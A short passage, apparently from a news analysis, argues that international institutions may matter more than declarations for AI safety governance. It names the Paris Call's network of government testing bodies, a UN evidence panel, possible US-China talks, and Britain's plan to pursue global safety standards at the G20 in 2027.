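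The institutions may prove more useful than the declarations. The Paris Call relies on an existing network of government testing bodies to make evaluation results comparable between countries, and the UN panel gives governments a shared account of the evidence. If the United States and China decided to negotiate, they would already have methods and experts to draw on. Both countries belong to the G20, where Britain intends to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the group in 2027.
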